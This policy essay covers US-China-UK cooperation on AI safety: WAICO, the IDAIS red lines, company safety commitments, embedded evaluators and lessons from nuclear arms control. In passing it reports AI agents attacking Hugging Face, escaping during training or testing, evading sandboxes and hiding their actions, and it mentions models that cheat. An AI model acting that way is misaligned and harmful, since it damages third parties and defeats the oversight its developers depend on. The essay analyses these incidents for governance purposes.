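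The United States was more willing to work through the UN before Trump returned to office. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China supported, and that July it supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. Both resolutions, like the summit declarations, contained no obligations.

Britain has been more supportive, though not especially active. It chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against letting the technology become a runaway horse. It joined the consensus on the 2025 resolution and did not oppose the panel's membership. But British ministers have focused mostly on bodies where they have more control, first the safety summits and AISI, and now the G20.

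China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a way to shape global governance outside the UN system, while Klerk.ru says it will use the UN as its central platform. Both can be true, since WAICO has its own treaty and can still bring its work to UN meetings. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He also said that every nation needed a seat at the table. That suits Beijing's argument, but it is equally an argument for using the UN, where every nation has a seat.

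### Concern about safety, or a bid for influence

The main evidence that Beijing takes AI safety seriously is what it says at home, since speeches at international conferences may be meant to impress foreigners. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee promised an oversight system for AI safety in a domestic reform plan. The following April, Xi told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and needed early warning and emergency response systems. The safety framework is also written for Chinese developers, and it warns them that AI might try to seize control. The government would have had little reason to tell them this if it cared only about its image abroad.

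China also has an ordinary reason to worry, because a ruling party that works so hard to control information would not want AI systems that nobody can control, whoever built them.

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO doesn't need authority to shape how the world uses AI. If officials in Indonesia or Ethiopia learn about AI on Chinese courses, adopt standards that Chinese engineers helped write, and build public services on open-weight models, Chinese companies will have an advantage there for years. Chinese companies already make the strongest open-weight models, so they also benefit from support for open-source software. American companies similarly benefit when the G20 adopts light regulation.

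Access to technology is the other motive. At the July conference Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times reads as a rebuke of American policy. He also criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips and said that AI should be a symphony rather than one country's solo, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità. A large group of countries that calls chip controls unfair would be useful to Beijing even if the group never wrote a safety rule. Beijing has itself discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, but it objects to Washington deciding whether they can.

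Both readings can be true. American officials also want both safe AI and a large American lead, and few people conclude from this that their fears about AI are fake. An agreement depends on how much China would give up for safety. So far it has given up little that outsiders can see. It took no part in the early summits' practical work on safety, it has no known rule requiring laboratories to report accidents with in-house models, and its companies keep publishing the weights of powerful models. This is partly because Western governments rarely ask China for anything specific.

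On this evidence, Beijing's concern about loss of control is probably real, but WAICO is poor evidence of it because its known functions fit a search for influence and access much better. A government that wanted to test China's sincerity could ask for something small and specific, such as a joint test of an open-weight Chinese model before its release. Agreement would be better evidence than another declaration, and if Beijing refused, it would at least have to explain why.

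### Britain's dealings with China

Britain is the natural country to make such a request, since it invited China to Bletchley and wants it to sign the Manchester Compact. Political contact improved in 2026. According to the Chinese account, Xi proposed joint research in AI and other fields when he met Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in Beijing in January. Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, later visited Shenzhen and discussed AI with people including Shaoshan Liu, who directs work on robots and other physical AI systems at a research institute there. *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (Liu, 2026) argues that Britain's strengths in science, law and governance complement China's in manufacturing and engineering.

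That is a case for general cooperation, and much of it concerns the economy. AISI provides a link that is more directly about safety. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. But the contact with China does not amount to a partnership like the one AISI has with CAISI, and AISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models don't depend on that contact.

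Britain has moved closer to the American side on technology. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration under Pax Silica with the United States and eight other countries, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology and reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier, and will set up working groups on subjects including security and the use of AI. The agreement doesn't prevent Britain from working with China on safety, but UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, notes that people see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica. Because Britain has joined Pax Silica but not WAICO, its claim to be an honest broker is harder to defend in Beijing.

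A dispute the same month showed how quickly a discussion of safety can become an argument about motives. A British cybersecurity report warned that China could use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It predicted that within two years China and Russia would be using AI regularly in cyber operations for geopolitical purposes. Beijing called this a smear. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said Britain was using the old pretext of hacking to bring in new measures that would hold back China's AI development, according to an AFP report summarised in Swedish by Omni in *Peking slår tillbaka mot brittisk cybervarning*.

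The forecast is plausible, since governments with strong hacking units have good reason to use a tool that makes them faster, and Britain had already blamed Chinese state-linked hackers for earlier attacks, including one on its Electoral Commission. But it is not evidence of a particular attack. Mao did not say whether China would use AI this way. She treated the warning as another attempt to contain China, much as her colleagues had treated the American chip rule.

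The dispute is awkward for AISI because hacking is one of the things it tests best. British officials can hardly share detailed hacking tests with a country they expect to attack their power grid, and Chinese officials might suspect that any British test would help justify further restrictions. The two sides could more easily start with methods for detecting when an AI agent leaves its sandbox or hides what it is doing. Both governments say they want people to stay in control of AI, and sharing these methods would reveal much less about how to break into a network.

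## Agreements among scientists and companies in the research hubs

Scientists in Beijing, Berkeley and Oxford discuss how to keep AI under control without waiting for their governments. They have agreed on some things AI should never be able to do, but few of them run frontier laboratories. Companies in the research hubs could act on such an agreement immediately. They have made safety promises too, most recently at the White House in September 2026, but American and Chinese firms have mostly made theirs separately, and few of the promises carry a penalty if broken.

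### Five meetings of scientists

Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogues. The participants are scientists, former officials and other experts who do not represent their governments, so they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the series' four founders as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, in Beijing; Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

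| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should register powerful models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No one should build AI that crosses any of five "red lines" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare for AI emergencies together, and developers should show their own governments that their models will not cross the red lines |
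| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should demonstrate safety before deployment, and countries should agree on red lines that others can verify |
| London, 2026 | Governments should treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat |

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists 19 names for the Ditchley statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Yao signed all three statements.

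The Beijing red lines are the most specific part. Under them, an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. OpenAI's agents came close to the line on cyberattacks when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The damage was small, but the line concerns what a system is able to do, so someone has to test how much harm the same agents could have done elsewhere. The Beijing statement alone does not specify who should do this or how.

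Participants at the Venice meeting proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, their proposals would let countries enforce common standards by refusing market access to those that ignore them. The London declaration is narrower and more urgent. Its signatories expected that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of a state's hacking abilities.

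It is hard to tell how much influence these agreements have. Yao advises the Chinese government, which in September 2026 updated its AI Safety Governance Framework to warn of "recursive self-improvement", two and a half years after the scientists set a red line against it. But Chinese officials could have taken the idea from American companies, which had been describing it publicly. Most IDAIS signatories also cannot stop the work that worries them by suspending their own research, as biologists did with some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s.

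### A shared list of research problems

Scientists have found it easier to agree on what to study. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a common research agenda, which became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The organisers drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and existing research plans, including those of AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and revised it after several rounds of comments.

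The resulting text groups the work under three headings: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are running. It is not binding, so a laboratory can agree that a problem deserves study and still spend all its money on something else. This is a large part of why so many different people could support the text.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes contributions from four researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and from staff at AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. China does not belong to the international network of testing institutes, so this is one of the few documents that Chinese scientists and scientists from the network work on together.

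### What rivals can safely study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks that joint research poses to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. A hostile partner could also use the project to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

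Safety and capability are often hard to separate. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which makes the models both better behaved and more useful. A rival that learns a better way to do this gets both benefits.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research to be among the areas more suitable for sharing. For example, if American and Chinese engineers developed a way to prove how much computing power a training run used, the method would check a claim the developer had already made, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. However, inspectors who visit a data centre could learn about its security, and one side could build in a secret flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a secret flaw harder to hide.

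Shared protocols also look promising because they mostly record what everyone already knows. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel between Washington and Beijing lacks. Scientists could draft one now without access to any AI model.

Tests of dangerous abilities are much riskier to share, because a good test of weapons skills also shows an attacker which steps are hardest. Bucknall and colleagues don't think this rules out all cooperation on testing, and general software for running tests, such as AISI's Inspect, reveals little sensitive information.

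These judgements about each kind of work don't measure what past projects leaked, but they fit how researchers already behave. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

### The promises made in Seoul and Beijing

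Companies made their first broad international promise on AI safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 of them agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to identify the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

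One of the original signatories, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), was Chinese. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later, and the total number of signatories reached 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. Britain's main frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, took part through its American owner.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made separate commitments through an industry alliance that works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and disclose more to the public. Much of this overlaps with what American companies say they do. The largest difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese ones do not require a company to name a point at which it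 would stop developing or deploying a model.

The Seoul signatories have a mixed record. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. That is a poor result given that signatories only had to publish a document by a fixed date, though the 12 included most of the American companies at the frontier. There is even less public evidence about the December commitments, because the Chinese signatories did not agree to publish comparable frameworks.

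Companies may also fail to follow the frameworks they adopt. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google published the first document about three weeks after releasing the model. It said it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute went no further because the Seoul text names nobody to settle such disagreements. OpenAI had published a framework well before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the company still missed several warnings.

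### The call to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry wanted to discuss the speed of AI development as well as its safety. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, echoed its title in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do enormous damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

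That forecast is Amodei's own estimate, and his company competes with OpenAI. His argument that slowing down makes more sense now than it did in 2023 is more persuasive. Early models could do too little for researchers to learn much about controlling capable ones. Current models cheat, hide things and attack computers, so researchers can study those behaviors. Amodei believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

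Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he calls barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

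Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to the same article. Musk's alternative would not address agents that escape during training or testing, as happened in July.

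Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models. The New Indian Express sees a contradiction. It cites a model of a two-country race, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the trailing country stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The two aims are not strictly incompatible, since a bigger lead makes it easier to be cautious, but chip controls also add to Beijing's distrust.

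### What the companies have done since

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moves from voluntary coordination towards legislation. He wants American law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to set a pace for the frontier as a whole. He still opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

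The second essay also describes steps that Anthropic is taking on its own. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, examines them in detail. Anthropic has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

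According to the blog, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the run starts, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. Its product launches also continued through the autumn. These criticisms are fair, since the measure is meant to reassure competitors. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It is much harder to know whether Anthropic would have needed the time anyway.

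In late November, OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish their figures too and proposed using them to judge the pace of progress. The figures would be useful for that, but each company would also learn how far behind it was. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams usually take more risks when they know this.

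### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The plan has moved fastest on embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

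Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level study a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can remove sensitive details. METR is at the third level, with similar publication rights but much wider access. It can object in public if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

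This is a real improvement on testing a model shortly before release. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June came from training runs and internal messages, which someone inside the company could have seen but a test of the finished model would not have revealed.

The arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Each company also chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement, so they may hesitate to upset it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about the industry, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are doing something useful but not giving the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

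### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, and also promises to assign an internal team to check that its controls work.

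The accord requires companies to use an outside auditor, which the Seoul commitments did not. But the Seoul commitments required a company to stop if it could not control the risk, while the accord only requires companies to fix the problems they find and does not limit the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also lets each company pick its own auditor and sets no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and both claim to comply.

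The companies agreed to meet and write shared standards, which could narrow those differences. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording leaves more room for legislation than Trump's description of the accord as self-policing.

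### The answer from China

No Chinese laboratory is known to have joined the pacing plan or admitted embedded evaluators. Amodei's second step is for companies in democracies, so Chinese companies could not have joined that part.

Chinese state media criticized the American executives' proposal within days. A China Daily editorial called it self-serving and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares. The executives do have that incentive. But the update to China's own safety framework, published the same day as the China Daily editorial, describes the same danger,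 so Beijing was objecting more to who made the proposal and on what terms than to the danger it described.

The laboratories have said little. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, a DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he rejected a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, and Chinese developers released 16 models in one month that autumn. In December, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese AI experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation. Those experts might accept shared tests or incident reports, but they evidently don't want limits on the pace of development that American companies designed.

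### What stands in the way

Even among American companies, an agreement to train models more slowly could be illegal, because competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Agreements on common safety standards are easier to defend. Amodei asked the American government for an exemption because of this legal risk, Infobae reports. The legislation he now proposes would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other, and it would also bind companies that refused to join such a deal.

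Scientists have more freedom to cooperate, but less than they once had. Bucknall and colleagues describe rules that require academics to check a foreign partner's military links, check sanctions lists and determine whether export controls cover the work. In 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to their country's military research from entering the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Meeting in Singapore or London avoids some of these obstacles, but a few days of discussion cannot replace months in the same laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment also lists hawkish attitudes in the United States and China among the obstacles to joint safety work.

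Commercial secrecy limits safety evaluations even within one city. METR cannot see how Anthropic designs its models, though some of that information could bear on the models' safety. A Chinese evaluator in San Francisco, or an American one in Hangzhou, would see far less. Evaluators from a country both sides trust might get more access. Singapore could be one such country, since it has already hosted the scientists.

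Chinese companies also need to keep their government's approval. They register public AI services with it, and they bought fewer Nvidia chips when officials discouraged the purchases. A laboratory in Hangzhou would therefore take a serious risk by promising American competitors that it would slow down while state media were calling the idea a trick. But if Beijing accepted a limit, this dependence would probably let it make its laboratories comply faster than Washington could under a voluntary accord.

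The Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments and the accord set no penalties. California's law comes closest, since the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own published safety framework. That is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing, and the risk of a fine can make them careful about what they promise. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy the California law and kept its main safety policy in a separate document. A regulator can enforce only the framework. Embedded evaluators could check Anthropic's conduct against both documents and publish what they find, but they cannot fine anyone or stop a training run.

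## Nuclear weapons: how rivals came to limit and inspect each other

In July 1988 American inspectors moved to the Soviet town of Votkinsk to watch the gates of a missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The two countries had needed 42 years to get that far. An ambitious plan failed in 1946, and in 1963 they agreed to a limited nuclear test ban that each could check without entering the other's territory. They also set up ways to warn each other, and only later let inspectors in. American and Chinese AI laboratories have no comparable arrangement. Since February 2026, however, no treaty has limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

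### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials were willing to give them up. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant that could help make a bomb, and spread those plants among countries so that no country would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. The committee thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough.

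Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. Violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto. Soviet resources would be surveyed before the Americans gave up anything, so Washington could have collected the information and then backed out. The Soviet Union proposed that disarmament come first. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, though only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

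In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. A fairer sequence of steps might therefore not have saved the plan, but the actual one gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse.

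*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will take the same view of any proposal that locks in one country's lead. An American offer to freeze AI training at today's level would meet this objection in Beijing.

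### Scientists in Geneva

A ban on nuclear tests was a smaller goal, since each country could keep its weapons. Fallout had made the idea popular. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Other countries could detect explosions in the air or the sea from a distance, but in 1957 the United States set off a small device, called Rainier, deep underground without releasing any radioactivity. From outside the country, such a test looked much like an earthquake.

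That year Britain suggested that technical experts study how to monitor a ban, and the Soviet Union accepted. After Moscow halted its tests in March 1958, Dwight Eisenhower, Harold Macmillan and Nikita Khrushchev agreed to hold a conference of scientists, according to the National Security Archive. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA.

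The scientists had one accepted way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every monitoring station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground drops first. The method works only if enough stations record that first movement clearly, so the scientists argued about how many to build.

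Richards and Zavales (1996) describe the bargaining over the number of seismic stations in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Soviet side wanted 100 to 110. The Americans calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT). William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 stations, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a network based on his proposal. The compromise let larger tests escape notice than the American plan would have, which was a political choice as much as a technical one.

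That left perhaps 20 to 100 events a year that the network could not identify. Inspectors would have to visit each site and search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to decide each case separately, with a veto.

### Three inspections or seven

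The agreement among the scientists soon weakened. In January 1959 the Americans said that new underground tests in Nevada had shown that the network was reliable only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 if it set it off in a huge cavity. Soviet delegates were outraged that anyone serious about a ban would spend money on ways to cheat. British experiments with TNT supported the theory, though digging a suitable cavity in secret would have been very hard.

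The two governments also bargained over a fixed number of inspections. The United States asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory in 1960, while the Soviet Union offered three. Time reported a later Western demand for at least 12. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more flexible, and by early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections while Khrushchev still offered three, according to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy. John Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even his number was too low.

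Daley points out that neither number came from a scientist's calculation. A simple calculation shows how much the choice between them mattered. American data from 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 sizeable events a year in the Soviet Union would be impossible to identify from a distance. Suppose there were 15, three of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would have caught at least one test 52% of the time, and seven would have done so 88% of the time. Even three inspections would therefore have made cheating very risky.

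The number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests mattered more, and the official estimate was far too high. In 1959 the American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number was about zero.

In July 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped trying to ban underground nuclear tests, and within ten days they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no inspectors and doesn't mention verification, because each country could detect explosions in those places by itself. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify compliance with it. The negotiators met that standard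 by leaving out underground tests, which they could not verify.

This greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the end of the 1960s, better instruments had brought monitoring to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, but there was not enough political support for a comprehensive ban. Governments did not conclude one until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

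### Britain inside, China outside

Britain's contribution to the test ban went beyond Penney's compromise. An emotional appeal from Macmillan helped bring the superpowers back to the table in 1962, and Britain was one of the treaty's three original parties. Because it had its own bomb, it was bargaining over its own tests as well as advising others. But it could not settle the dispute over inspections. Today Britain has respected AI testers but no large frontier company, so it is better placed to repeat Penney's role than Macmillan's.

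China refused to sign the treaty, calling it a fraud that protected the monopoly of three nuclear powers, and demanded the complete destruction of nuclear weapons instead. It also had a practical reason to refuse, since Moscow had stopped helping with its bomb programme in 1959 and a ban would have forced Chinese scientists to hold their first test underground, which is harder. Kennedy had his negotiator ask Khrushchev about possible joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first bomb, above ground, in October 1964.

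China later accepted several limits, once it had less to lose from them. It held its last atmospheric nuclear test in 1980, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The 1963 treaty could achieve a good deal without China, which had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, but an AI agreement could not, because Chinese laboratories are already only months behind the frontier.

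### Warnings, rules at sea and routine notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev often took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages between teleprinters over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of hasty translation, and operators sent test messages every hour.

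The hotline proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a nearby carrier. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American intervention. Moscow could watch the aircraft and check their actions against his message.

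The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to use standard signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. They would normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit either country's fleet. Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986.

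In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in each capital, staffed day and night and connected by a direct satellite link. Most of their work was deliberately routine. Before a test launch of a long-range missile, for instance, one centre gave the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The staff used fixed forms so that a duty officer could process a message without guessing what it meant.

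| | Hotline, 1963 | Notification centres, 1987 | US-China incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | National leaders | Duty officers | Not announced |
| Purpose | Explaining actions in a crisis | Giving notice of launches and other listed events | Warning of serious AI incidents |
| What triggers a message | A leader's judgement | Terms of an agreement | No published definition |
| Routine use | Hourly tests | Regular notices | None known |

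The incident channel has the same purpose as a hotline, but most of what it needs to do is closer to the work of the notification centres. A president can say where American aircraft are going because he commands them, but he doesn't command a company's AI agents, and Chinese officials can't watch those agents as Soviet officers could watch aircraft. The hotline therefore supports the case for a direct line but gives little guidance on how governments would learn of an AI incident.

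The rules for navies avoided having to define "dangerous" by forbidding particular acts, such as aiming a gun at a passing ship. Washington and Beijing could likewise list acts by AI agents, such as copying themselves onto a foreign server, and have technical staff review the year's cases together. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a captain who broke the rules answered to an admiral, while an AI developer may not know what its agent has done.

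A closer precedent dates from 2013, when the United States and Russia agreed to use their notification centres for questions about serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to complain about Russian hacking during the American election campaign, but Moscow never accepted responsibility. Such a channel can help governments deal with accidents but can't make them admit to deliberate acts.

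### Missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping lead to later treaties. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

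Under the treaty, inspectors first checked each side's declared list of missiles and bases, then watched the missiles being burned, crushed or blown up. After that, each country could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A team named the site only after landing in the host country, which then had nine hours to take the team there. Britain was not a party to the treaty but separately agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to the American missile bases at Greenham Common and Molesworth.

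The Soviet SS-25 missile caused particular trouble because the treaty allowed it, but its first stage looked very like that of the banned SS-20. Because the Votkinsk factory made the SS-25, inspectors there could X-ray what left it. At missile bases, they held neutron detectors against the closed canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two produced different patterns of radiation. The inspectors could tell them apart without learning how the warheads worked.

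The treaty also avoided the most secret parts of the weapons. Each side could remove the warheads and guidance systems before destroying a missile, so the negotiators never had to agree on how to inspect a warhead. The two sides verified that the missiles were destroyed and accepted that the nuclear material would survive.

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned, and after that neither government had a routine way to check on site for banned missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections might not have prevented the dispute, since Russia could have kept a new missile away from the sites that the treaty opened. The United States also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

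### After New START

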